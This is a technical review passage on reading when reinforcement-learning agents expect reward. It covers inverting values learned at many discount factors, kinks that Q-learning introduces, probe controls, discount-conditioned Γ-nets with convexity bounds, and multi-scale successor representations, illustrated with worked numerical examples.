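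They suggest that similar lapses in the second task are due to chance, but the training signal may also contribute. Suppose the jackpot is 100 steps away and all values are exact. The undiscounted TD error is then (1 − γ) γ^99 × 36. This is about 0.13 for a horizon of 128 steps and zero without discounting. It is also practically zero for a horizon of 2 steps, because the value is close to zero both before and after the step. A gate that has settled on a very short horizon therefore gets almost no signal to leave it until the agent is near a reward.

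Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, use a rule instead of a trained gate. Their agent has five discount factors from 0.70 to 0.99 and measures how clearly one action stands out from the others in the current state. It relies mainly on its short horizons when the actions look about equally good, and moves towards the long ones when one action is clearly better. They reason that short horizons are safer before the agent has learned much.

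In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent needed an average of 204 steps per episode over all of training. The best agent with a single discount factor needed 217, even though Albelaihi and Altahhan had chosen that discount factor with hindsight. Giving the five horizons equal weights also took 217 steps, so the gain here came from adjusting the weights and not just from having several horizons. Across eight simple tasks, the method beat the alternatives on the two with the most delayed rewards and roughly matched them on most of the others.

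An agent can have several discount factors without having a bank. Albelaihi and Altahhan mention a 2026 agent by Chen and colleagues that splits the reward into components and gives each its own discount factor. Each of its values adds up a different component, so combining them does not show when any one component will arrive.

### The horizon an agent uses and the reward it expects

A gate's weights show which values decide the agent's next action, but not when the agent expects reward. An agent may put all its weight on γ = 0.99 both in a state where the reward is 5 steps away and in one where it is 50 steps away. Two runs of Samiei and colleagues' agent that behave in the same way can also expect the same rewards at the same times while their gates give more weight to different horizons, because the weights don't affect the agent's action where all ten tables agree on the best one.

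The weights may change even when every reward still arrives at the same step. Albelaihi and Altahhan's measure of how clearly an action stands out depends on the size of the values, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the differences between actions ten times as large, so the measure rises and the agent shifts to longer horizons.

The weighted average of the discount factors is a convenient summary, and it rose from 0.78 to 0.82 during training in Mountain Car. Albelaihi and Altahhan warn against treating it as the discount factor of an equivalent agent. For example, an equal mixture of 0.70 and 0.99 has an average of 0.845, but a reward 20 steps away keeps 41% of its value in the mixture and only 3% at a discount factor of 0.845.

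To find out when these agents expect reward, an observer has to invert the separate values from before the gate mixes them. Samiei and colleagues' tables are better suited to this than most, because Expected SARSA trains all ten on the policy that the agent follows. In Albelaihi and Altahhan's agent, each head learns by Q-learning, which computes the head's target as if the agent's next action will be the one that head values most.

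## Do all the values describe the same behaviour, and the agent's own expectations?

Inversion tries to find one expected reward sequence that fits all the values in a bank, so the values must all be for the same policy. With Q-learning they may not be, because each head learns the value of always taking the action with the highest estimated value at its own discount factor.

The fork from Samiei and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. The left branch pays 10 at once and the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ². They are equally good where

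50γ − 50γ² = 10,

which happens at γ = 0.28 and γ = 0.72. Between these two points the right branch is better, and outside them the left branch is. At discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the best values are therefore 12.5, 10 and 10, with the first belonging to the right branch and the others to the left. The table shows what exact inversion makes of them, assuming that all rewards come by step 2.

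| Values used | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left branch at all three discount factors | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Right branch at all three | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Best branch at each | 21.4 | −24.1 | 12.8 |

The last row fits its three values perfectly but describes neither branch. It shows a loss at step 1, where the right branch has its gain. The values contain no errors, so learning them more accurately would not help.

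Adding heads makes exact inversion worse. From the nine best values at γ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, it gives an immediate reward of −35 and a reward of about −350,000 at step 6, so an observer would notice that something was wrong. A more cautious observer, who looks for the three rewards that best fit all nine values, gets 8.3, 13.6 and −13.6. An agent that acts on any one of these discount factors always takes the same branch, but these rewards look like a sensible forecast for an agent that usually turns left and sometimes right.

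### Kinks as a warning

The best value is 10 for γ up to 0.28, rises to 12.5 at 0.5, falls to 10 at 0.72 and stays there. Its slope jumps from 0 to 22 at 0.28 and from −22 to 0 at 0.72. No single policy can have a value with such kinks, even if it chooses at random. The value of one policy is a power series in γ, which is smooth at every discount factor below 1 if the rewards are bounded.

A kink is therefore a sign that the heads' values describe different behaviours. The slope always jumps upwards at a kink, because the best value is the higher of two curves, and the curve that becomes the higher one is rising faster, or falling more slowly, than the other. A kink can be found by adding the values of a head's two neighbours and subtracting twice the head's own value. With heads 0.01 apart, the result is 0 on the left branch, −0.01 on the right branch and 0.135 beside each kink. Independent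 errors of 0.01 in the values would change the result by about 0.024, so these kinks would still stand out. A poor fit is another warning sign, and here the three rewards of 8.3, 13.6 and −13.6 give values that differ from some of the nine by as much as 0.76.

An observer who finds a kink can still invert the heads on one side of it. If the agent acts on γ = 0.99, the heads above 0.72 all have the value 10, and inverting them correctly recovers a single immediate reward. However, these heads cover a narrower range of discount factors, which makes the inversion more sensitive to noise.

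The absence of visible kinks is weaker evidence. With only a few heads, a kink can fall in the gap between two of them, and a network may round it off. Many similar options can also blend into a curve that looks smooth. In the Pathworld task of Fedus and colleagues, path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. With enough paths, the best value is close to 0.43/√s, where s = −ln γ (within about 2% for discount factors above 0.96). This is also the Laplace transform of a continuous stream of reward with rate 0.24/√t at delay t. Inverting the best values would therefore suggest that the agent expects small rewards from the start, although every path gives only one reward, at its end.

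### Training every head on one policy

Policy evaluation avoids the problem. In a TD update, the methods differ only in how head i values the next state s′:

| Method | Target for head i |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ_i × the head's own highest action value in s′ |
| Expected SARSA | r + γ_i × the head's action values in s′, averaged under the agent's policy |
| Shared next action | r + γ_i × the head's value for one action in s′, the same for every head |

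The shared action can be the one the agent takes next or the one its acting head prefers. The agent of Samiei and colleagues uses Expected SARSA and picks some actions at random, with the random share falling from 100% to 5% during each task. Values learned with Expected SARSA include the effects of this exploration. At the fork, an agent that chooses at random 5% of the time and otherwise goes left will turn right on 2.5% of its visits. Inversion should recover its expected rewards, which are 9.75, 1.25 and −1.25.

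The observer also has to read every head at the same action. Taking each head's highest action value instead brings back the kinked curve, however well the heads were trained. Q-learning does no harm at the fork itself if the observer compares the heads' values for a single branch, since the agent has no choices left after the turn. It does do harm one step before the fork, because each head's target already includes the value of whichever branch has the highest value under that head.

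The formula that Fedus and colleagues use to combine values also assumes a single policy, although they learn the values by Q-learning. This makes no difference in Pathworld, where the agent chooses only once. In an Atari game, the agent chooses repeatedly, so the heads may describe different policies.

In actor-critic agents, the actor selects actions and the critic estimates the value of the actor's behaviour. A critic with many discount factors normally meets the one-policy condition, although its estimates lag behind changes in the actor. *Multi-timescale Reinforcement Learning by Value Reconstruction* also explicitly trains the values to agree. Its agent includes a network that reconstructs the reward sequence from action values at several discount factors, and training penalises errors in the reconstructed rewards and values. This should make the values easier to invert. But agreement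 is not enough, because the values can all match a reward sequence that the agent will never receive.

### The Lunar Lander network

The spacecraft agent of Masset and colleagues is an interesting candidate for inversion because, besides the head that chooses its actions, it has 25 heads with discount factors equally spaced from 0.6 to 0.99. All the heads share two hidden layers of 512 units. The input is eight numbers that describe the craft's position, motion, tilt and contact with the ground. Each head returns a value for each of four actions (doing nothing or firing one of three engines).

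Masset and colleagues write that all the heads learn the consequences of the acting head's policy, because each head's loss updates the action that the agent took. This reason is insufficient, because ordinary Q-learning also updates the action taken. It differs from policy evaluation in which next action its target uses, and the paper calls its losses Q-learning losses without specifying that action. If every head uses the acting head's choice, all the values describe the same behaviour. If each head uses the action it values most, they may not, because a distant touchdown adds little to the values of a head with a horizon of 2.5 steps. Anyone who wants to invert these values should first check the simulation code, which Masset and colleagues have published.

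The accuracy test that revealed the myopic learning bias does not settle this question. The test used the rewards that the agent went on to collect from 25,000 states after training, discounted at 0.99, as the true values. It measured how often each head put two states in the same order as the true values did, averaged over ten networks.

Choosing between states only requires their values to be in the right order, but inversion requires each head to have the right value at its own discount factor. The test doesn't check this, because it compares every head with returns at γ = 0.99 and is unaffected by scale. Halving all the outputs of a head at γ = 0.9 would leave its ranking of states unchanged, but combining it with a correct head at γ = 0.99 in the two-value formula would place a single reward 7 steps too late.

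The recorded landings could provide a better test. Discounting their rewards at each head's discount factor gives the agent's true values to compare with that head's estimates. If the heads evaluate the agent's policy, the two should match. If each head's values instead assume the actions it rates highest, its estimates should be higher wherever those actions differ from the agent's. A gap would not be conclusive, because Q-learning with neural networks tends to overestimate values anyway, but a close match would suggest that the heads evaluate the agent's policy.

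### Whose expectation is it?

Even if all the heads correctly evaluate one policy, the agent may not use all of them to choose actions. In Samiei and colleagues' agent, a mixture of all the tables selects the action, so changing any table can change what the agent does. In the Lunar Lander network, deleting the 25 extra heads after training would not change any of its actions. These heads learned from the agent's own experience and helped shape the layers they share with the acting head, so it is fair to call their outputs the network's predictions, but not the reasons for its choices.

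*Representation over Routing* deliberately separates what an agent predicts from what drives its actions. Its Lunar Lander agent uses PPO, a common actor-critic method, and learns values at several timescales. The actor learns only from long-term advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour over a long horizon. The paper reports that mixing signals from different timescales can disrupt training. An observer who decoded a near reward from such an agent's short-term values would learn something about its predictions but little about why it acts as it does.

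Most agents have only one discount factor. An observer can freeze the weights of such an agent's network and train new heads on its internal features at other discount factors. A new head can be accurate even if the agent never predicted when reward would come. For example, if the features include the distance to a goal, the head can learn from the observer's data how long the trip takes.

The difference matters most when the agent's expectations are wrong. Suppose an agent has learned that a chest five steps away contains a reward, and someone has since emptied it. The agent's own values still predict a reward five steps ahead, which explains why it walks to the chest. A head fitted to new runs with the empty chest would correctly learn to predict no reward there, but that prediction wouldn't match what the agent expects.

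Simulation has the same limitation. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that explains an agent's choices by splitting an action value over time. The system runs a model of the environment forward to see which rewards follow, so the agent doesn't have to be retrained to predict each reward. The result is a forecast of what will happen if the model is right, which may differ from what the agent's values imply.

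### Controls for fitted readouts

A fitted head is a kind of probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. A probe can score well because the network represents the property or because the probe itself learned to compute it. Comparing it with a probe trained on the raw observations helps to separate these explanations. So does fitting the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of the network.

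Shuffling the labels provides another check. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's, a difference they call selectivity. In one of their comparisons, a layer of a language model was no more accurate than a random representation but had much higher selectivity, so accuracy alone would have missed the difference. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when the network is untrained, so it depends on the network as well as the probe. The shuffled control is therefore worth running on both the trained and the untrained network.

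For reward timing, it matters what the control shuffles. If most episodes end after about 200 steps, a readout can predict the time to the final reward quite well by estimating how many steps have passed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a probe could predict success from a state's position in the text. Its control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the average for each position. All 50 probes still beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. An equivalent control for an agent would swap future reward sequences between runs at the same step.

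Those sequences should stay intact, because neighbouring states share most of their future. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole trajectories in this way. On its three tasks, the control probes did no better than guessing from position, while nearly all the real probes were almost perfect.

### What probes have found in game-playing agents

The most thorough recent example is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game. For every square of the board, a linear probe with only 160 parameters predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. A second probe did the same for the agent's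 own movements. Both did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses this information. They built levels with a short and a long route, and tried to make the agent plan the long one by adding the probes' learned directions to its activity. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent solved the level by the long route.

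| Layer changed | Agent's route, learned directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, learned directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and some worked much better than others, so the control was necessary. The learned directions still did much better, especially in the third layer. This is strong evidence that the plans influence behaviour. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reads a Sokoban agent's plans directly from individual channels of the network, which avoids the risk that a trained probe computes the plan itself.

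These plans contain the direction of each push but not its timing. The same is broadly true of work on chess. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines the network that proposes moves in the engine Leela Chess Zero. The paper mainly uses activation patching, which copies activity from a run on an altered position into a run on the original to see how the chosen move changes. Jenner and colleagues had earlier used this method and found that activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the current move. None of these studies decodes how much reward the agent expects at each delay.

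*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for expected reward in language models. The reward is 1 or 0 and comes only when the model has finished its answer, so the value is the probability of success and contains no information about when the answer will be complete.

A network can contain a prediction without acting on it. In *TDHook* (2025), linear probes on a PPO agent that balances a double pendulum predicted the agent's next action better from its value network than from the raw observations, although the value network does not choose the actions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports a case in chess where a network's learned habits override its look-ahead.

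Interventions can also miss a prediction that the agent uses. Removing one direction from the activity may change nothing because the same information is available elsewhere in the network. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that such a removal "is not a necessity test".

The same test for reward timing would change an agent's features so that the decoded reward moves further away, then check whether the agent chooses differently. The result depends on how the agent chooses. If it acts only on its value at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after 5 steps and a reward of 1.106 after 15 steps are equally good, so swapping one for the other should not change its choice. Delaying the reward without enlarging it could change the choice, but so could making the reward smaller. Timing affects this agent's choices only through its value at γ = 0.99, even if its other heads predict the timing correctly.

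## Can a network be trusted at discounts it was not trained on?

A discount-conditioned network takes γ as an input, so an observer can compute its value estimate at any discount factor. The network outputs an estimate even for discounts it was not trained on, and the output doesn't show whether training covered the discount. How much to trust the estimate depends largely on whether the discount lies between ones used in training or outside their range.

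### How Γ-nets work

The most thorough study of such networks is still the one from 2020 by Sherstan and colleagues, who call them Γ-nets. The input is a description of the state, followed by the discount factor γ and the effective horizon τ. Each step of experience trains the network at several discount factors:

1. Pick a set of discount factors.
2. For each one, run the network on the state the agent left and on the state it reached.
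3. Compute the TD error for each discount factor, using the same reward and the same two states.
4. Add up the resulting corrections and change the shared weights once.

In the Atari experiments, the set contained eight discount factors. Two always corresponded to horizons of 1 and 100 steps, three came from uniform draws of γ, and three came from uniform draws of whole-number horizons. The mixture matters because uniform draws of γ between 0 and 0.99 give a horizon of more than 10 steps only 9% of the time, while uniform draws of the horizon do so about 90% of the time.

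The same unevenness explains why the network receives both γ and the horizon τ, which is divided by its maximum of 100. Horizons of 50 and 100 steps have nearly the same γ (0.98 and 0.99), but their scaled τ values (0.5 and 1) are easy to tell apart. Horizons of 1 and 2 steps are easier to tell apart by γ (0 and 0.5) than by scaled τ (0.01 and 0.02).

Values also differ greatly in size across discount factors. A reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 2 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the long horizons would produce the largest errors and dominate the updates to the shared weights. Sherstan and colleagues therefore multiply each TD error by 1 − γ. This has the same effect as training the network on (1 − γ)V, a weighted average of the future rewards, and dividing by 1 − γ afterwards.

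The scaling also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.01 in the weighted average becomes an error of 0.1 in the value at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99. A regularised inversion that treats all the values as equally accurate would therefore rely too much on those at long horizons. Multiplying each value, and the matching row of weights in the matrix L, by 1 − γ corrects for this.

### A square wave, a robot arm and Centipede

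The first test signal was a square wave that switched between −1 and 1 and repeated every 100 steps. After 50,000 steps of training, the predictions followed the true discounted sums closely at all the horizons shown. Over 100 runs per design, a network given only γ as its timescale input did better at short horizons, and one given only τ did better at long ones. A network given both had the lowest errors at every horizon.

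In the second test, a person used a joystick to make a robot arm move a rod around the inside of a wire maze 50 times in about 12 minutes. The network predicted the speed of the shoulder joint. For comparison, Sherstan and colleagues trained a separate predictor at each of four discount factors, with the same settings but no timescale input. The table gives the total absolute error over the recording.

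| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Γ-net | Fixed-discount predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1025 | 1124 |
| 0.9666 | 30 | 602 | 822 |
| 0.98333 | 60 | 379 | 440 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 273 | 253 |

The Γ-net was 9% to 27% more accurate at the first three discount factors and 8% less accurate at the last. The last is the upper end of the trained range, and training included it at every step, so too little training there can't explain the lower accuracy. The network may do worse there because it can draw on similar discount factors only below it. Both predictors were trained and tested on the same recording, so the figures measure how well they fit that recording, not how well they would predict new movements.

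The Atari test is closest to the case of an observer reading an agent. Sherstan and colleagues took a Rainbow agent that had learned to play Centipede, froze it, and trained Γ-nets on the 512 features in its last shared layer. The Γ-net is a fitted readout that predicts the reward the agent will collect rather than the reward it expected. To find the true values, they saved 269 states from the game, continued play 1,000 times from each, and averaged the discounted rewards.

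"Gamma-Nets: Generalizing Value Estimation over Timescale" compares the Γ-net with separate networks trained at nine fixed horizons from 1 to 100 steps, and reports a small loss of accuracy. Its plots divide every error by the largest one at the same horizon, so they rank the designs but do not show whether the values were off by 1% or by 30%. An observer would need to know the size of the error before inverting the values.

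Four ways of combining the timescale with the features performed about equally well, including appending the two numbers to the list of features. Scaling the errors by 1 − γ clearly helped in Centipede, but with agents trained for longer on five games, it generally improved results at short horizons and worsened them at longer ones.

During tuning, some networks achieved the lowest squared error by returning the same value for every state, so Sherstan and colleagues also required predictions to correlate with the true values. A readout that fails this test contains no information about when a particular state leads to reward, even if its average error is low.

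### Interpolating between fixed discounts

A designer who has values only at fixed discount factors can estimate those in between by linear interpolation. Sherstan and colleagues tried this with their fixed-horizon networks, at eight horizons between 1.5 and 90 steps. The interpolated values were more accurate than the Γ-net's, whether they interpolated over γ or τ.

This result is stronger than it looks because the Γ-net would have trained on five of the eight test horizons (15, 30, 50, 70 and 90), while the fixed networks on either side never had. The horizons drawn from the τ scale during training were whole numbers, and the published settings imply that the Γ-net trained on each of these five roughly 38,000 times. Sherstan and colleagues suspect that the fixed networks won because they were more accurate to begin with.

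The experiment also gives little evidence about how accurate a Γ-net is at discounts it has not trained on, because the random draws covered the whole range. No test left out a band of discount factors to see how well the network would predict values there. Every test also stayed within the trained range of 1 to 100 steps, and Sherstan and colleagues claim accuracy only inside it.

Interpolating between discounts adds its own error. A reward of 1 after 20 steps is worth 0.12 at γ = 0.9 and 0.36 at γ = 0.95, whose horizons are 10 and 20 steps. At a horizon of 15 steps, its true value is 0.252. Linear interpolation over the horizon τ gives 0.240, and over γ it gives 0.280. Interpolating ln V linearly over ln γ gives exactly 0.252, because the relationship between the two is linear for a single reward.

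Inversion does not require interpolation. Interpolated values add no information to the original ones, and a modest number of well-spaced discount factors is enough for the accuracy that learned values allow. An observer can use the discounts at which the values are most reliable. Sherstan and colleagues, who wanted to feed predictions to an agent's policy, similarly came to think that several fixed heads were the best approach, with the Γ-net as a more compact alternative.

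Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport*, study the wider problem of predicting what a network would output if its designer had chosen a different setting, such as another weight on part of the reward. They argue that simple interpolation is unlikely to work because outputs can change with the setting in complicated ways. The values of one fixed policy are much easier to predict across discounts, because they must follow a power series in γ whose coefficients are the expected rewards.

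### Other networks with a discount input

In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Xu, van Hasselt and Silver let an agent adjust its discount factor, γ, during training. Values learned for an earlier γ would then be out of date, so the value and policy networks both receive γ as an input. On 57 Atari games, the median score was 268% of human performance with this input and 183% without it. The same agent with γ fixed at 0.995 scored 212%.

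The input was clearly useful, but these scores do not measure how accurate the values are at other discounts. The agent trains on one γ at a time, so its values for discounts it no longer trains on may be out of date. Changing γ also changes the policy, so the values at different discounts describe different behaviours.

An agent can use many discounts without having γ as an input. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) learns 32 policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999, but its network receives only the number of the policy, coded as a list with a single 1 in it, so no input corresponds to a discount between two of the 32. Each policy also has its own bonus for exploring, so their values don't form a bank. The neural-network version of Albelaihi and Altahhan's agent likewise has one head for each discount factor and no output for discounts in between.

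The best recent evidence comes from networks that predict future states instead of rewards. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) train a network to generate states that a given policy will visit, with γ setting how far ahead those states lie. The network receives γ, 1 − γ and the logarithm of the effective horizon, and they found that this combination made it more sensitive to the discount. Each policy stays fixed when γ changes, so its predictions at different discounts describe the same behavior.

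They found that long horizons were less accurate and made training less stable, and they added a training signal that ties each long horizon to a shorter one. For values, the relation behind it reads

V(s, γ) = V(s, β) + (γ − β) E[Σ β^t V(s_(t+1), γ)],

where β is the smaller discount factor and s_(t+1) is the state t + 1 steps from now. With β = 0 this is the ordinary equation behind TD learning. With a larger β, it builds the long-horizon value from a short-horizon one and from long-horizon values many steps later, so there are fewer links along which errors can build up.

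Farebrother and colleagues measured accuracy at γ = 0.995 as the average distance the predicted states would have to move to match real ones. For one type of policy, the new signal reduced this distance from 7.29 to 5.25 in the largest of three mazes and from 4.40 to 4.22 in the smallest.

They also show predictions at γ = 0.998, a horizon of 500 steps, although the highest training discount they list is 0.996, a horizon of 250. The predicted positions still roughly follow the real ones with the extra signal, but many lie on routes through walls without it. This is the closest thing to a test beyond the trained range, but it consists of pictures from one task, not measured errors.

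Planning worked about equally well with the two versions, because the planner mostly relied on horizons of 50 to 100 steps, where both were accurate. An agent's success is therefore no evidence that its network is accurate at horizons the agent seldom uses.

Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, attribute the difficulty to the long tail of the discount weights. Even at γ = 0.99, 5% of the weight falls on steps more than 300 steps ahead. Their network takes a number of steps as input instead of γ, so they can cap the horizon during training.

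### Beyond the trained range

Suppose a network trained on discount factors up to 0.99 is used to estimate a value at 0.999. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, the correct value rises from 100 at γ = 0.99 to 1,000 at γ = 0.999. One of the network's inputs, γ, has increased by only 0.009, but the other, τ divided by 100, is now 10 and never exceeded 1 in training. There is no general reason to expect a neural network to be accurate so far outside its training inputs.

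Scaling helps in this example because (1 − γ)V equals 1 at both discounts, so the network only has to keep its output constant. But scaling can't supply information that the shorter horizons lack. A reward of 1,000 that arrives after 1,000 steps is worth 0.04 at γ = 0.99 and 368 at γ = 0.999. Unless the learned values are accurate to within a few hundredths, this reward can't be detected in them, and no network design could use them to determine the correct value at γ = 0.999.

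Best values, which Q-learning estimates, pose a further problem because they may have a kink beyond the training range. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that, with finitely many states and actions, the set of best policies changes at only finitely many discount factors, but training gives a network no sign of a change beyond that range. At the fork, the right branch is best at γ = 0.7. Extending its curve smoothly to γ = 0.9 gives a value of 4.5, but the best value there is 10.

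(The term "horizon generalization" can also mean something else. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it refers to policies that learn to reach nearby goals and then also succeed with distant ones.)

### Checking a value at a new discount

The most direct check is to run the agent many times from the same state, discount the rewards at the new γ and average the totals, as in the Centipede test. This requires a simulator that can return to a saved state. The runs also have to be long, since covering 95% of the discount weight takes about 300 steps at γ = 0.99 and 3,000 at 0.999.

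A check that takes less compute uses the TD error, also called the Bellman error, at the new discount. If the network's values are right, the TD errors from each state average zero. Their squares do not, because chance makes individual errors vary even when the values are exact. Suppose an agent receives 1 at every step, so the correct value at γ = 0.999 is 1,000, but the network returns 100. The TD error is then 1 + 0.999 × 100 − 100 = 0.9 at every step, which is easy to notice next to rewards of 1.

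Small TD errors can still add up to a large error in the value. Writing δ_t for the TD error t steps from now, and adding up the discounted errors along a run, all the intermediate estimates cancel, which leaves

true value − estimated value = E[Σ γ^t δ_t].

An average TD error of 0.01 at every step therefore means that the value is off by 1 at γ = 0.99 and by 10 at γ = 0.999. The formula also shows why checking only the state of interest is not enough. If the network returns zero at every step until the reward of 1,000 arrives, the TD error is zero for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 1,000, so a check that stopped after 500 steps would find no error.

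Both checks compare the network's outputs with what really happens, so values that correctly represent an agent's mistaken expectation will fail them. Other checks use only the network's outputs and test whether any sequence of expected rewards could have produced them.

The simplest check applies when no expected reward is negative. Raising γ then increases the weight of every later reward, so the true value can't fall. If a network's estimate drops from 1.8 at γ = 0.99 to 1.7 at γ = 0.995, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

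### Bounds from convexity

The slope of ln V against ln γ gives a stricter check. This slope equals the mean delay to reward, which never falls as γ rises because distant rewards gain weight relative to near ones. The curve is therefore convex, so a straight line between any two of its points never runs below it.

Take the values V1 and V2 at two trained discount factors γ1 < γ2. The two-value formula from the second section gives the delay t and size R of the single reward that would produce both. On logarithmic axes, the value of this reward, R γ^t, is the straight line through the two points. Convexity then gives

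V(γ) ≤ R γ^t between γ1 and γ2, and

V(γ) ≥ R γ^t above γ2 or below γ1.

The second line follows from the first. If the true value at some γ above γ2 were below the straight line through the values at γ1 and γ2, then a straight line from the value at γ1 to that lower point would pass below V2, which convexity rules out.

The table applies the bounds to exact values at 0.9 and 0.99.

| Expected rewards | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.99 | Upper bound at 0.95 | True value at 0.95 | Lower bound at 0.999 | True value at 0.999 |
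|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 after 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 after 2 steps and 1 after 20 | 0.93 | 1.80 | 1.35 | 1.26 | 1.91 | 1.98 |
| 1 at every step | 10 | 100 | 36.9 | 20 | 124 | 1,000 |
| 1 after 2 steps and 1,000 after 1,000 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 369 |

The bounds are tight for rewards within the trained horizons. In the last two rows, the lower bound at 0.999 is correct but nearly useless. Using closer discount factors helps a little. For a reward of 1 at every step, using the values at 0.98 and 0.99 raises the bound from 124 to 185 but makes it more sensitive to small errors in those values.

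An upper bound beyond the trained range requires a limit on the rewards themselves. If no expected reward exceeds M, the value can grow by at most M times the increase in the effective horizon:

V(γ) ≤ V2 + M(τ − τ2).

With rewards of at most 1, the second row's value at 0.999 must lie between 1.91 and 902. Inside the trained range, the value at any discount must lie between the values at the two neighbouring trained discounts. This is the main reason to trust the network more there. If it is accurate at the neighbouring discounts, an observer can detect any large error between them, but a wide range of values outside the trained range would pass every check on the outputs.

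Penalties break these rules, but an observer who knows the largest possible penalty can correct for this. If no expected reward is below −c, adding c to every reward makes every expected reward non-negative and adds c/(1 − γ) to the value. The checks then apply to V + c/(1 − γ). They become less sensitive, because the added term may be much larger than V.

Values can pass the checks even if they don't all describe one policy. The curve of best values can have a kink where the best policy changes, but the slope jumps upwards there. This only makes the curve more convex, so kinks never violate the bounds.

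### Smooth errors

When each discount factor has its own head, part of the error often varies irregularly from one discount factor to the next. No sequence of rewards fits such values well, so an observer can notice the error from the poor fit. A discount-conditioned network's values and their errors both vary smoothly with γ. The values of real rewards do too, so inversion may turn the errors into false rewards that fit the network's values perfectly.

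For example, suppose a network's error at each γ is

0.01 × (32γ³ − 48γ² + 18γ − 1).

Suppose the network's error at discount γ is −0.01 + 0.18γ − 0.48γ² + 0.32γ³. This error never exceeds 0.01 in either direction between γ = 0 and γ = 1, and it changes sign only three times. But it is also exactly the value of a reward sequence of −0.01, 0.18, −0.48 and 0.32 at steps 0 to 3, so exact inversion adds these to the real rewards. For a smooth polynomial of degree five within the same limits, the false rewards include 11.2 at step 3 and −12.8 at step 4.

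Querying the network at more discounts doesn't help. A thousand outputs along the curve are all consistent with the same false rewards, so the errors neither average out nor show up as a poor fit. Regularisation removes most of the alternating rewards in these examples, since they hardly affect the values, but it can't remove errors that resemble a plausible change in the rewards. If the network's values are correct at γ = 0.98 but drift to 5% too high at 0.99, the delay calculated from those two values for a single reward is almost five steps too long.

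Differentiating the network's output with respect to γ has the same weakness. An observer who fits the readout can look for such errors by training several copies from different random starting weights and inverting each one. Rewards that appear in only some of the results are probably errors, but the copies may share other errors because they have the same design and training data.

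## Can the same method show when a state will be reached?

The successor representation is the expected discounted number of future visits to a chosen state s′. The expected number of visits at any one step is the probability of being in s′ at that step, so

M(s, s′) = Σ γ^t P(s_t = s′ | s_0 = s),

where s is the current state and s_t is the state t steps later. This has the same form as V(γ), with probabilities in place of expected rewards. The values of M(s, s′) at many discount factors therefore determine how likely the agent is to be in s′ at every future step, as long as they all describe the same policy.

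Take an agent that moves around a cycle of three states, A→B→C→A, forever. Starting from A, it is in C at steps 2, 5, 8 and so on, so

M(A, C) = γ² + γ⁵ + γ⁸ + … = γ²/(1 − γ³).

| Discount factor | M(A, A) | M(A, B) | M(A, C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.69 | 3.32 | 2.99 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 33.67 | 33.33 | 33.00 | 100 |

The total over all states always equals the effective horizon, because the agent is in exactly one state at every step. Probabilities are somewhat easier to recover than rewards because they can't be negative and must add up to 1 over all states at each step, so an observer can rule out any answer that breaks these rules.

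### The whole table at one discount

With few states, an observer may not need several discounts at all. Momennejad (2024), in *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines*, gives the successor representation in matrix form. If T is the table of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, T² contains the probabilities for two steps, and so on. Adding them up gives

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)^(−1),

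where I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Solving for T gives

T = (I − M^(−1))/γ,

and the powers of T give the probability of every state at every step.

This calculation hardly amplifies errors. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in one entry of M changes each transition probability by at most about 0.011. Errors build up over many steps, but an observer who has the whole table should still prefer it to inverting across discounts. However, the calculation needs M for every pair of states, which is impractical to obtain in large environments.

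### One entry at many discounts

*Predicting the Future with Multi-scale Successor Representations* (Momennejad and Howard, 2018) proposes that the brain stores successor representations at many discounts, and that the way a single entry M(s, s′) changes with γ shows how far away s′ is. The goal was to recover the order and distance of future states without using the whole table.

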